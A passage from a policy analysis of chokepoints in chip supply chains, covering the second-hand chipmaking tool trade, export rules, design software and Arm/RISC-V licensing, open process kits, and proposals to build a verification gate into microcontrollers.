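A ban on new chipmaking tools does not restrict the second-hand trade, and the factories that make gate drivers, power transistors and older microcontrollers rely on that trade. Many of these factories run tools built twenty or more years ago and buy others of the same age when they expand.

### Why old tools keep running

Chipmakers built most of today's 8-inch lines in the 1990s and early 2000s. They have little reason to replace the tools, because the chips made on these lines gain little from smaller features, the owners wrote off the purchase price long ago, and a new tool can mean requalifying every chip that passes through it. When a pump, valve or robot arm wears out, a technician can replace just that part. A tool's working life therefore depends more on the supply of parts than on its age.

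New 8-inch tools are also expensive. SurplusGLOBAL, a South Korean dealer in used tools, explains on SEMI's website that toolmakers had to develop new supply chains and sometimes train new engineers to support these tools. It expects their prices to keep rising.

An old tool can gain value in storage. According to an analysts' report on the used-tool dealer SurplusGLOBAL (김 and 권, 2025, *반도체 중고장비 시장의 빈티지 와인 딜러*), a tool in short supply reportedly sells for 30 percent more after one year, 60 percent more after two and 90 percent more after three.

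### How tools change hands

Most used tools come onto the market when a chipmaker moves to a newer node, switches from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers or closes a line. TSMC, for example, announced in 2025 that it would end 6-inch production over two years. The seller usually invites bids. 김 and 권 cite an industry estimate that chipmakers sell 7,000 to 8,000 front-end tools (which process wafers rather than cut and package chips) this way each year. Dealers store the tools, often refurbish them, and sell them to fabs, including those of TSMC, UMC and SMIC. SurplusGLOBAL (2026) claims to have traded more than 60,000 tools in 26 years.

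Some tools never pass through a dealer. Infineon lists its own surplus on its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* page, including a furnace for 8-inch wafers that it never used. Micron sold an entire fab to another American chipmaker. Online auctions are also starting. SurplusGLOBAL held its first in 2026, for back-end (packaging and testing) tools, and reports more than 40 buyers from countries including China, Malaysia and the United States.

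Accounts differ on how much of the used-tool trade the toolmakers handle themselves. 김 and 권 write that ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron do not take part directly. But QYResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Insights, Forecast to 2030* lists the first three among the leading firms, and ASML has long sold refurbished versions of its older machines. Wang and Wang report in *Japanese equipment suppliers bank on used equipment market* that Japanese equipment suppliers are also entering the business. The toolmakers' share matters because governments that already restrict their new sales could restrict their used sales in the same way.

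### Size, buyers and prices

No government publishes statistics on the trade in used chipmaking tools, and private estimates of its size differ by a factor of two or more. QYResearch puts it at $3.97 billion in 2023. The Business Research Company's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Global Market Opportunities And Strategies To 2035* gives $2.1 billion for 2020 and growth of over 16 percent a year, which implies about $4.4 billion in 2025.

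김 and 권 give a much higher figure for 2025, $9.8 billion, which fits the industry's rule of thumb that used sales are about a tenth of new sales. The estimates may differ in whether they include back-end tools or toolmakers' refurbished machines. The evidence supports only a range of $4 billion to $10 billion.

QYResearch attributes $1.04 billion of its 2023 total, or 26 percent, to China. North America accounts for 21 percent and Europe for 12 percent, leaving about 41 percent for everywhere else, including Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is therefore a leading buyer, but most used tools go elsewhere.

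Used tools are also a small part of what China buys. Even if China bought 26 percent of a $10 billion used-tool market, it would spend about $2.6 billion a year, compared with the $51.1 billion it spent on all chipmaking equipment imports in 2025. Restricting only used tools would do little while Chinese fabs can still legally buy new dry lithography machines. It would matter more after a ban on new ones, because buyers would then turn to the second-hand market.

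According to 김 and 권, over 70 percent of the trade in used tools is in tools for mature nodes, and 8-inch tools make up about 35 percent of used sales, compared with 15 percent of new sales. Global Information, a seller of market reports, calls 8-inch tools the largest segment. By either estimate, the trade is concentrated in equipment that makes power and analog chips.

No public price index exists for used tools, so dealers' sales are only a rough guide to prices. Revenue at the dealer SurplusGLOBAL rose from 126 billion won in 2020 to 235 billion in 2022, fell to 166 billion in 2023 and recovered to 252 billion (about $185 million) in 2024. Revenue depends on quantities as well as prices, but these figures are consistent with Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments*, which describes Chinese firms bidding up used tools during record chip demand.

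The market is tight again. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, reports that buyers now wait more than a year for new tools, while fabs in China, India and Vietnam compete for a shrinking supply of used ones. SurplusGLOBAL's claim that its auction brought prices about 70 percent higher than ordinary sales is weaker evidence of a tight market because it compares two ways of selling and comes from the seller.

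### How export law treats an old tool

Whether a chipmaking tool needs an export licence depends on what it can do, where it is going and who will use it. Its age makes no difference, so a fifteen-year-old immersion machine faces the same technical limit as a new one with the same lens. The American limit for lithography is a resolution of 45 nm, calculated with a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.25. By this calculation, the resolution is 52 nm for a dry 193 nm machine, 78 nm for a 248 nm machine and 140 nm for a 365 nm machine. All three are too coarse to be covered by the limit. Most of the furnaces, etchers and deposition tools that a 90 nm line needs also fall outside the technical controls.

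Whether a used tool needs an export licence also depends on the buyer and the destination. An old etcher that can go to an unlisted Chinese chipmaker without a licence needs one if the buyer is SMIC or an advanced fab, and almost any chipmaking tool needs one for Russia. American export rules still apply to American goods after the first sale, so a Korean fab that resells an Applied Materials etcher to China is re-exporting an American product and has to check the rules again. Whether a tool built elsewhere needs a licence depends partly on its American content.

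Fortune (2023) reported that politicians and think tanks had proposed extending controls to older chips and equipment. In October 2023, the Biden administration allowed TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix to keep supplying legacy equipment to their plants in China.

### Sellers who held back

At least two large sellers have gone further than the law required. According to Mobile World Live, the Financial Times reported in 2024, based on accounts from three traders, that Samsung and SK hynix had been storing used tools since 2022 instead of selling them. One source said the companies feared trouble with Washington if the machines reached China, and another said some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia.

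Accounts of the report differ on which sales Samsung and SK hynix stopped. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* describes a halt in sales to Chinese buyers only, whereas The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness* describes a worldwide halt. Samsung said only that it followed American export rules, and SK hynix declined to comment.

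By August 2026 the two companies had a commercial reason to keep their tools. 김 found that they were increasingly reusing old equipment in their own mature lines and in advanced packaging. This keeps tools off the market as effectively as caution did, but only while the boom lasts. If demand for chips falls, both companies will have equipment to sell, and their only reason not to sell it will be fear of American penalties.

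### The case that nobody can control this trade

The used market scores poorly on the four-part test. It has many sellers, and even a well-known dealer such as SurplusGLOBAL has only 2 to 5 percent of a market worth $4 billion to $10 billion. Buyers have substitutes, since Chinese firms make capable etching and deposition tools and SurplusGLOBAL has developed a way to convert 12-inch etchers for 8-inch wafers. The tools are spread across hundreds of fabs and warehouses, and old models keep entering the market as owners upgrade.

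The quantities are also large compared with what a determined producer needs. The 20 million controllers for 4 million small drones would fit on about 6,500 eight-inch wafers. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month could make them in three weeks, and might need 200 to 300 front-end tools. If a third of the tools that chipmakers put out to bid each year are for 8-inch wafers, the annual supply could equip roughly ten such lines. (In practice it would be fewer, because the tools have to match each other and the process.)

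A control on toolmakers' own used sales would miss a good part of the used-tool market. Global Information estimates that the top ten firms earned about 71 percent of the market's revenue in 2023, and some of those ten are independent dealers. Even if the market is only $4 billion a year, the other 29 percent is over $1 billion.

### Parts, service and know-how

The counterargument is that a tool can't make chips without spare parts, trained technicians, a steady supply of gases and coatings, and a recipe, meaning the temperatures, pressures and times that produce working chips on that model. Servicing continues long after a sale, so a government that controls it has many more chances to intervene. According to Fortune (2024), Washington pressed allies that year to limit servicing for Chinese firms and to restrict exports of spare parts and chip chemicals.

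The argument that ending servicing would disable tools is fairly convincing for immersion machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools and swap parts, so it is plausible that, as some experts expect, advanced tools would fail within a year if both companies left. The servicing ban in the MATCH Act would stop software updates as well as parts. But ChinaTalk points out that toolmakers often hire local subcontractors for this work and that unauthorised parts vendors are common in the industry. The bill is also vague on whether the ban would cover ASML's laser suppliers.

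Toolmakers have already been ending support for 8-inch equipment for commercial reasons, and the fabs that use it have kept running. TrendForce puts the use of 8-inch capacity in 2026 at nearly 90 percent, which would be impossible if tools failed soon after their makers ended support.

Independent firms now fill much of the gap. SurplusGLOBAL's online market listed about 60,000 parts from around 100 sellers in August 2026, according to *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다* (박, 2026). The company's own figure that month was about 200,000, perhaps because it counts more types of listing. SurplusGLOBAL also repairs parts, strips idle tools for components and keeps a database of the parts in major tools. Its subsidiary EQ Global, which makes and repairs parts, has two production companies in Wuxi, China, and a foreign ban on servicing would be hard to apply to them.

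The independent supply has weaknesses. 박 reports that a single missing part can stop a tool and cause losses across a whole production line, and that fabs have had to call many suppliers to find one. Refurbishing also takes skill. A technician repairing a Japanese tool needs to read Japanese as well as understand the machine, because the manuals are mostly in the maker's language. SurplusGLOBAL has a commercial interest in stressing these shortages, since it sells a solution to them. But they are plausible, and a coordinated ban on parts would probably make old lines less reliable and more expensive to run.

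Restricting spare parts would need a wide coalition, including South Korea, which Fortune describes as a leading supplier. It would also miss some of the simplest equipment. Lithography machines that use 248 nm or 193 nm light need specialised lasers from a few firms, but 365 nm machines, which can make power transistors and many older gate drivers, use mercury lamps. Restricting chemicals looks no easier, since Chinese suppliers already sell some of the coatings used with 365 nm light.

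Restricting servicing is therefore a stronger control than restricting sales for immersion machines, but a weak one for the older tools that make most of the chips on the path to a motor. Servicing those older tools only at fabs that make certified chips would also fail, because a fab that already manages without the toolmaker has little to lose by refusing the condition.

### What a register would need

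If governments cannot stop these tools from moving, they could at least try to record where they go. A register would help to identify the fabs that a rule on certified chips has to cover, and would show new capacity before it produced anything. For each tool it would need:

- the maker, model and serial number, checked against the maker's shipping records
- the wafer size and the technical values that export law uses
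- the owner, the address and the type of chip made there
- every sale, move, refurbishment or conversion, reported by both buyer and seller
- the date of scrapping, and any major parts that went back on sale

Dealers already collect some information about used tools. SurplusGLOBAL's market standardises the maker, model and specifications of each listing, and 김 and 권 report that the trade is adopting blockchain records of a tool's history. Neither is a public record of where a tool is now. To create one, governments would have to require owners to report where their tools are, including after sales within one country, which export law does not cover.

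The paperwork would be modest, as 7,500 sales a year is about 30 per working day. Counting the tools already in fabs would be much harder, so it would make sense to start with lithography machines. Every patterned layer passes through one, and ASML, Nikon and Canon built most of those in use. Without Beijing's cooperation, though, the register would record a machine's export to China but not what happened to it afterward.

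Signs of a failing register would include a total far below the 7,000 to 8,000 tools that the industry thinks it sells by bidding each year, and a steady trade in parts for models listed as scrapped. Customs data could help, but the international tariff heading for chipmaking machines, 8486, does not separate used from new. Investigators would have to look for countries that import far more equipment than their fabs could use, or for shipments that appear in one country's exports but not in the destination's imports.

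The most direct way to check the register is to compare the number of machines it lists at a fab with the number the fab's output requires. If an older lithography machine runs three-quarters of the time and exposes 80 wafers an hour while running, and each wafer needs 20 exposures, the machine can handle about 2,200 wafers a month. A fab that ships 10,000 wafers a month needs about five machines. If the register lists two, about three are missing from it.

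## Restricting design software and processor licences

Even a fully equipped fab cannot make a microcontroller without a file that describes the chip. Most designers produce that file with software from three companies, and many build their microcontrollers around a processor from a fourth, Arm. These companies are subject to the laws of the United States, Germany or Britain, whose governments could tell them to refuse certain customers or to supply only customers who include a proof gate.

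### From a chip idea to factory files

Designers of a digital chip first describe it in a language that resembles a programming language. The description specifies what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. For a microcontroller, it covers the processor, the memory and the peripherals, such as the timers that produce a motor's pulses. A proof gate would be one more block in this description.

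A synthesis program turns the description into a list of simple logic circuits and the connections between them. A place-and-route program then gives each circuit a position on the silicon and draws the wiring. Other programs check that the drawing follows the fab's rules, matches the list of circuits and lets signals arrive in time. The result is a file, usually in GDSII format, that holds the shapes for every layer. Engineers call sending this file to the fab "tape-out".

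*Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz, 2026) lists three requirements for this work: a design, the software tools and a process design kit. The kit contains the data the software needs about one foundry's production line, such as minimum wire width and spacing, the thickness of each layer and models for simulating the transistors. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes the kit for quantum chips as the core "contract" between designers and the fabrication process, and the same is true of ordinary chips. Most foundries release their kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a foundry can turn a designer away by withholding the kit.

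A processor core is a ready-made design for the part of the chip that runs programs. A microcontroller vendor that licenses one saves years of work and gets the compilers and other software that already exist for that core. But the vendor usually designs the timers and output circuits itself, so a gate inside the licensed core would not control the pins that lead to the motor unless the vendor wired the rest of the chip to allow it.

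### The design software ban of 2025

Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the German company Siemens bought its design software business in the United States. The three hold more than 70 percent of China's design software market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to all three. The letter to Cadence required a licence for any sale of design software or related technology involving a party in China or a Chinese military user anywhere. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that BIS had normally used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, and that applying one to a whole country was new. The software fell under two export codes for lightly controlled items, so the requirement applied however advanced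 the customer's chips were, covering Chinese designers of washing-machine controllers as well as designers of AI chips.

The requirement lasted less than six weeks. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its quarterly and annual financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). On 2 July, the company announced that BIS had cancelled the restrictions with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports a similar cancellation for Cadence, whose letter was dated 23 May.

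The episode is better evidence about the politics of these controls than about their effect on chips. BIS showed that it could cut off a country's access to the leading design software within days, without publishing a rule. But Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a reply to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports that Washington lifted it as part of a trade deal. A safety rule would need the restriction to stay in place for decades, but within weeks the US government had a more urgent use for this one in trade negotiations.

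The ban lasted six weeks, too short a time to show how much a longer one would have reduced Chinese chip design. Kirkland & Ellis notes that copies already installed in China were unaffected, although the vendors could not supply updates, patches or other services. Designers of leading-edge chips need frequent updates because their foundries keep changing the process. Designers working at 130 nm need them much less, because the process design kit may have changed little in ten years. Commercial licences usually expire after a few years, so a lasting ban would eventually affect these designers too, but by then they would have had time to find other software.

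*China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in August 2026, says that successive American restrictions on design software and equipment have led China's industry to speed up work on domestic alternatives. A later American rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concentrates on advanced AI chips and the data centres that rent them out, so it does not restrict designers of ordinary microcontrollers.

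A vendor could make supply conditional by programming its software to withhold the final file unless the design contained an approved gate. But designers combine programs from several suppliers and move files between them in standard formats, so the check would work only if every supplier of software for the final step adopted it. Some of those suppliers now give their software away.

### What open tools can make

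The best-known free design software is OpenROAD, a place-and-route system funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Designers usually pair it with Yosys, a synthesis program, and a related project, OpenLane, packages the two with the necessary checks. Anyone can download, copy and modify all three.

Basilisk is probably the largest chip made entirely with open tools, an open kit and open designs. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 34 mm<sup>2</sup> chip with a 64-bit processor that can run Linux. The chip reached 62 MHz at its normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one. The designers reused their method for a simple 5 mm<sup>2</sup> microcontroller, which ran at 80 MHz, five times the clock rate of the 8-bit chips that have flown drones.

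Open-source design tools produce larger and less efficient chips than commercial tools do. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a pair of digital circuits, using the same 130 nm kit and 50 MHz clock. With open tools, a small control circuit took up 53 percent more area and used 118 percent more power. A larger filter circuit took up 2.1 times the area and used 3.3 times the power. The power figures are simulated, and Freitas and colleagues had not yet measured finished chips.

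*ForgeEDA* (2025) compared only the synthesis step, where Yosys produced circuits 1.77 times as large and 1.20 times as slow as those from a Synopsys program. Yosys also failed on 4 of the 20 designs because it could not read them. Synthesis seems to be the weak point of open tools in general. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) swapped the steps of an open and a commercial toolchain one at a time, and found that power rose noticeably when Yosys replaced the commercial synthesis program.

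Open-source design tools are catching up with commercial ones, though. Sauter and colleagues wrote a program to help Yosys read industrial designs and tuned the synthesis step, which made Basilisk's logic 2.3 times as fast and cut its area from 1.8 to 1.1 million gate equivalents. After adjusting for the production process, the finished chip was about 10 percent slower than a similar one made with commercial tools. Benini and colleagues are now using open tools on a 22 nm design, and have raised its speed from 231 to 360 MHz and cut its area by 42 percent.

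How much the remaining gap between open and commercial tools matters depends on the chip. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) concludes that commercial tools clearly outperform open ones, and that the open kits, at 55 nm and above, cannot support AI chips. A microcontroller can tolerate much more inefficiency. Even if open tools doubled the area of a proof gate, the extra silicon would cost only a few cents. For the same reason, inefficiency would not stop anyone from designing a controller without a gate.

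Gate drivers are harder to design with open tools because they are mostly analog. Freitas and colleagues laid out an analog oscillator with open tools, but it took more manual adjustment than commercial software would have. They recommend commercial tools for designs that need precise analog layout.

### Open kits and the closure of Efabless

Google and the American foundry SkyWater released the first foundry-backed open-source process design kit, for a 130 nm process, and GlobalFoundries followed with one at 180 nm, according to Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation’s CHIPS Alliance* (2023). The German research institute IHP offers another at 130 nm. A Chinese foundry, ICsprout, released a 55 nm kit in October 2025.

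| Open kit | Country | Examples of designs | Ways to get chips made |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWater 130 nm | United States | Student and research circuits, including a memory game | Shared runs through ChipFoundry |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm | United States | RISC-V chips, one able to run Linux; a copy of the 8-bit Z80 processor | Shared runs through wafer.space |
| IHP 130 nm | Germany | Basilisk; simple microcontrollers | IHP's own shared runs |
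| ICsprout 55 nm | China | A RISC-V chip running at 100 MHz | ICsprout's test runs |

A set of masks costs too much for a student or a small company, so designers share one. On a shared run, or shuttle, an organiser collects dozens of designs, arranges them on one set and divides the cost. For several years the main organiser for open designs was Efabless, a small company that closed in February 2025.

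Efabless's closure stranded customers at every stage. Tiny Tapeout divides its share of a manufacturing run into small tiles, which it sells to individuals from €185. Its *Efabless shuts down* reported that one run was waiting for packaging and another was still inside SkyWater's fab. Tiny Tapeout paused the run that was then open and later confirmed that nobody would manufacture it. The fab and the kit still existed, but small customers had lost their route to manufacturing.

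Replacements appeared within months. Two engineers founded ChipFoundry, which bought Efabless's patents and technology (ChipFoundry, 2025) and scheduled its first SkyWater run for September 2025. Tiny Tapeout explains that ChipFoundry's runs go ahead only if designers fill at least half the places. Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free runs, set up wafer.space in Singapore to use the GlobalFoundries process. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* lists a price of $7,000 for 1,000 chips and notes that the process fits only about half as many circuits into a given area as SkyWater's. Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180*, written after the company tested its first working chips from there, quotes prices from $4,000. Even Cadence has organised a SkyWater run, which carried five designs by the engineer Tim Edwards (LibreCores, 2026).

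Use has since grown well beyond its earlier level. Fernando Guarin, a director of the engineering association IEEE, counts 1,686 participants in 27 countries who submitted 200 designs to one of IEEE's programmes by May 2026. The designs are mostly teaching projects, and the chips cost $4 to $7 each, several times as much as an average microcontroller.

The organisers of shared runs were a chokepoint for small designers, but only for about seven months. A government that tried to use it would also miss large companies that can pay for their own masks, and those companies design nearly all the microcontrollers on sale.

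### The Chinese kit

Zhejiang University and the Zhejiang provincial government set up the foundry ICsprout in 2021. It worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ECOS Team, which develops open design tools. ICsprout says in its documentation that it built its own kit partly to avoid "the influence of overseas open-source tapeout policies", a fairly direct statement that it expects foreign restrictions.

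The kit is still incomplete. ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025) explains that the first version includes basic logic circuits and input and output circuits, but not their full layouts. ICsprout plans to add memory and clock circuits with outside help. It prohibits commercial mass production with the kit and expects to support only small test runs for the foreseeable future.

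Progress has still been quick. Benini and colleagues said in April 2026 that practical designs on the ICsprout kit were some way off. Four months later, 王 (2026), in *ECOS Studio*, reported that the ECOS Team had used open tools to make a working RISC-V chip that ran at 100 MHz. An earlier post by the ECOS Team (2025) claimed nearly the same ability at 110 nm and offered a batch of free production runs.

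The 55 nm node matters because many current microcontrollers use it, and fabs can make 55 nm chips without immersion lithography. ICsprout also has a 55 nm process with embedded flash memory and a 180 nm process suited to gate drivers, but the open kit does not cover either. If it did, a Chinese designer could design both main chips in a motor drive without foreign software or a foreign kit. ICsprout released the kit under the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and reuse it, so no government can now withdraw it.

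### What Arm could refuse or require

Arm, based in Cambridge, England, designs processor cores, but other companies make and sell nearly all the chips that contain them. A microcontroller vendor typically pays a fee to use a core and then a royalty on every chip it sells, usually a small percentage of the price. The vendor receives the finished design of the core and is not allowed to change most of it. A few large companies hold a broader architecture licence, which lets them design their own cores for Arm's instruction set.

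Arm could refuse to supply a customer, as it did in May 2019, when it told its staff to stop working with the Chinese company Huawei after the United States restricted sales to it. Months later, Arm concluded that its recent designs were of British origin and that it could continue supplying them. A refusal by Arm therefore depends on the British government as well as the American one.

Arm could also require a gate. Licensees already have to run Arm's validation tests before they sell chips, so Arm could add a test for an approved gate. Including the gate's design free with every new core would save vendors some of the redesign work, which is the main cost of adding a gate. Licensees also report how many chips they ship so that Arm can calculate royalties. If Arm agreed to share those reports, they would give a government better information about who makes microcontrollers than it can get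 from teardowns.

However, the condition would apply mainly to new licences. Vendors already have contracts for the cores they use, and many of those cores are more than ten years old but still adequate for a pump or a window motor. Breaking the contracts would be difficult. In 2024 Arm gave the chip designer Qualcomm notice that it would cancel Qualcomm's licence, but it withdrew the notice after a jury largely sided with Qualcomm.

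Vendors can also do without Arm. Microchip's 8-bit AVR chips, some of Texas Instruments' motor-control chips and many of Infineon's car chips use their makers' own instruction sets. A vendor that wants a modern 32-bit core without Arm's licence conditions can use RISC-V.

*中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰*, an article from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports that designers of Chinese graphics processors have already moved almost all new work to RISC-V in case politics interrupts their licences, and keep Arm only as an option for customers abroad. Microcontroller designers have the same reason to move, and their programs are smaller to convert.

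### RISC-V

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed and published the RISC-V instruction set. Anyone may build a processor that uses it without paying a fee or asking permission, but the processor's design need not be open. A company can keep its RISC-V core secret or sell licences for it much as Arm does. Other groups publish their cores, including the one in Basilisk. The software tools, process design kit and fab may each be open or closed, whether or not the core is open.

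Several companies sell RISC-V microcontrollers. Espressif, GigaDevice and WCH are Chinese, and WCH sells one for around ten cents. Renesas, of Japan, offers one with a core it designed itself. The British company Raspberry Pi sells a microcontroller with both Arm and RISC-V cores, and the user chooses which to run. Changing instruction sets can therefore be easy for simple programs, but it would be much harder for a car maker, which has to requalify its steering software.

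Manufacturers are approaching 2.5 billion RISC-V cores a year, according to figures from the standard's governing body cited by Indiana state legislator Christopher Judy in *Washington’s chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*. Judy also writes that RISC-V accounts for roughly one in four new computer chips, but that share is too high for the number of cores. Even if each core were in its own microcontroller, they would amount to only about a tenth of annual microcontroller sales, and many are in other kinds of chips. Nvidia puts dozens of small RISC-V cores inside each of its graphics processors, and it expected to ship about a billion of these cores in 2024.

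Beijing supports RISC-V as protection against American sanctions. Reuters reported in March 2025 that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage its use nationwide. Judy says that Beijing is building it into finance, energy and telecommunications. The state also supports RISC-V through the ECOS Team's free production runs for students. According to 鉅亨網, Chinese members hold five seats at the top level of RISC-V International, the governing body.

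鉅亨網 reports that a retired American colonel has urged Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to place RISC-V under export control because it gives China a route around American restrictions. Judy proposes narrower limits, which would require export licences for finished RISC-V chips above a performance threshold and bar companies on the American restricted list from leading RISC-V International. He argues that nobody can control the export of a specification, and that ordering American engineers out of the standards work would only speed up China's progress.

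The objections to restricting the RISC-V standard itself are strong. American export law generally exempts published information, and RISC-V International moved from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 to avoid American controls. Restricting American participation would also hurt the American companies that use RISC-V, such as Google, Qualcomm and Western Digital. Requiring licences for finished chips would avoid these problems, but a performance threshold would exempt every microcontroller.

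### Could either force a gate into microcontrollers?

Design software and Arm's cores both have few suppliers, whose customers are fairly easy to identify, but they fail the four-part test because substitutes are available. Giving up Synopsys would hurt a designer of AI chips much more than a designer of 130 nm microcontrollers, whose chips would be somewhat larger and use more power. The substitute for Arm, the RISC-V instruction set, is free to use, and microcontrollers based on it already sell for ten cents. Neither chokepoint is likely to last, since each threat to use it gives Chinese companies another reason to develop replacements.

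The more hopeful argument is that open designs still need a foundry, and every foundry checks a customer's file against its own rules before making masks. On shared runs, the organiser does even more. FOSSi Foundation (2026) reports that Leo Moser, who worked on wafer.space's first run, wrote its automatic check for submissions and a template for customers' chips. Tiny Tapeout supplies a selection circuit that connects every customer's circuit to the outside. An organiser could put an approved gate there.

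A foundry could refuse any microcontroller file from a larger customer that lacked the gate. American rules are already similar at advanced nodes, where foundries exporting logic chips must presume they are restricted unless the designer meets certain conditions. The check would be harder at mature nodes. A program can easily recognise an exact copy of an approved gate among the shapes in a file, but to establish that every command to the output pins passes through the gate, the foundry would also need the list of circuits and connections, which customers often withhold.

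Open designs have an advantage here because outsiders can inspect the whole gate. Sauter and colleagues argue that open tools and kits let anyone verify a chip step by step without trusting the companies involved. A gate that a government forces on other countries' manufacturers would need to be verifiable in this way, particularly in China, where officials might reasonably suspect a hidden off switch.

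When design kits and tools are closed, sharing a chip design takes months, even between willing parties. When Benini and colleagues tried to give other researchers a clock circuit, the permissions took six months on average, and they had to start again for each new recipient. OpenTitan, an open security chip design that can verify signatures, went into production in 2025 with Google's support.

Inspecting a design doesn't prove that the finished chip matches it, so someone would also have to compare samples with the design under a microscope. The larger limit is that only foundries whose governments require the check would have to do it, which would leave out Chinese fabs unless Beijing agreed. Manufacturers such as Infineon and Texas Instruments, which make many chips in their own fabs, would be checking their own designs.

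Denying design software or Arm licences for the sake of proof gates would therefore not be worth much political effort. Governments would do better to pay for an open, tested gate that vendors could add cheaply to both Arm and RISC-V chips. The European Union already plans to contribute €20 million to a €50 million project on open design tools, and Benini and colleagues want foundries to release an open kit between 65 and 28 nm. Making the gate inspectable would be a good reason to fund such a kit, although the kit would be just as useful to people designing chips without a gate.

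### Signs of failure

If governments try these controls anyway, several developments would suggest that they are not working:

- ICsprout lifts its ban on mass production, or adds embedded flash memory to its open kit.
- The three big software companies lose market share in China while the number of new Chinese chip designs holds steady or grows.
- After Arm adds a gate to its new cores, vendors keep launching products with its older ones. Arm's royalty reports would show this early.
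- Vendors start to sell RISC-V versions of their existing Arm microcontrollers that fit the same circuit boards.
- A government offers to relax the control in talks about something else, as Washington did in 2025.

The annual count of RISC-V cores is a poor guide, because one new graphics processor can add more to it than thirty microcontrollers do.

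## Requiring microcontroller vendors to build in the check

An open gate design helps only if microcontroller vendors put it in their products. These vendors design their own chips, so unlike toolmakers, they can tell a certified chip from an uncertified one. They also look like a chokepoint, because a handful of them sell most of the world's microcontrollers.

### How few vendors there are

Infineon of Germany earned 23.2 percent of the world's microcontroller revenue in 2025, according to Omdia figures in heise. Its share was 17.8 percent in 2023 and 21.3 percent in 2024, according to Infineon (2025). NXP of the Netherlands, Renesas of Japan, STMicroelectronics (ST) of Switzerland and Microchip of the United States came next. The five companies together earned about 80 percent of the revenue, and many smaller sellers, including Texas Instruments, shared the rest.

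The microcontroller market is less concentrated than these figures might suggest. Infineon contributes about 540 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the other four vendors, which average 14.2 percent each, add at least 810. An uneven split among those four, plus the smaller vendors, might bring the total to 1,500. That is about as concentrated as a market with seven equal firms, and slightly less concentrated than the estimate for mature foundries. The vendors' advantage as a control point is that none of the five largest is Chinese.

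Market concentration differs between sectors. Infineon's *Analyst Call Q2 FY26 Intro Statement* (2026) puts the company's share of automotive microcontrollers at 36 percent in 2025, up from 32 percent a year earlier. That share alone adds about 1,300 points to the concentration index, and two rivals with 16 percent each would take the index past 1,800, the threshold for high concentration. ST leads in general-purpose microcontrollers, a category defined to exclude automotive and secure chips, according to a post on its own forum, *STM32 ranked number one in general-purpose microcontrollers for the fifth consecutive year* (Maxime_MARCHETTO1, 2026). This category includes many of the chips in small drones, pumps and robot joints, and Chinese vendors are stronger in it than in automotive chips.

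Good worldwide data on vendors' shares of the number of chips sold are hard to find, but data from China, which accounts for about 40 percent of microcontroller revenue, give a rough idea. Infineon, Renesas, NXP and ST sold about 47 percent of the microcontrollers bought there in 2024. One domestic company sold nearly 13 percent of them but took little more than 1 percent of the revenue, because its chips cost about five US cents on average. A rule that covered 80 percent of revenue could therefore miss much more than 20 percent of the chips.

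### What the chips already contain

Many current microcontrollers have three security features that a proof gate would need:

- **Secure boot.** When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change checks the signature on the main program and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong.
- **Key storage.** The chip keeps cryptographic keys in memory that the main program cannot read. Some automotive chips have a separate processor for this job.
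- **Locked debugging.** Engineers read and change a chip's program through a test port, which the machine builder can close before sale.

Demand for such features is growing partly because of regulation. Silicon Saxony's *Infineon extends its leading position in the global microcontroller market* (2026) reports that Infineon designs its latest automotive families to meet ISO/SAE 21434, a vehicle cybersecurity standard, and is preparing its chips for the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Most of the act's duties for makers of connected products start in December 2027.

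None of these features is a proof gate, though. Secure boot verifies who wrote the program but doesn't check the commands it later receives, so a correctly signed program will carry out a dangerous speed command that an intruder sends over the plant network. Customers also usually have to switch the features on, and many don't. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the read-out protection of popular microcontrollers in the laboratory, so a gate built from the same parts would need independent testing.

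Some microcontrollers with Arm's M23 or M33 cores come closer because they can be divided into a protected side and an ordinary side. On many of them, the machine builder can reserve particular output pins for the protected side, so the main program has to go through it to move anything. A builder could program a simple gate this way on chips already on sale.

### From optional feature to default

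Vendors could make a gate standard in stages:

1. Governments and vendors agree on a public format for permissions. Each permission names the chip it applies to, the limits it sets and the time it expires, and carries a signature.
2. When a vendor next revises a chip family, it places the gate between the circuits that generate output signals and the pins that carry them. The gate always lets the machine stop.
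3. At the final factory test, when vendors already write serial numbers into their chips, the vendor adds the public key of the body that signs permissions.
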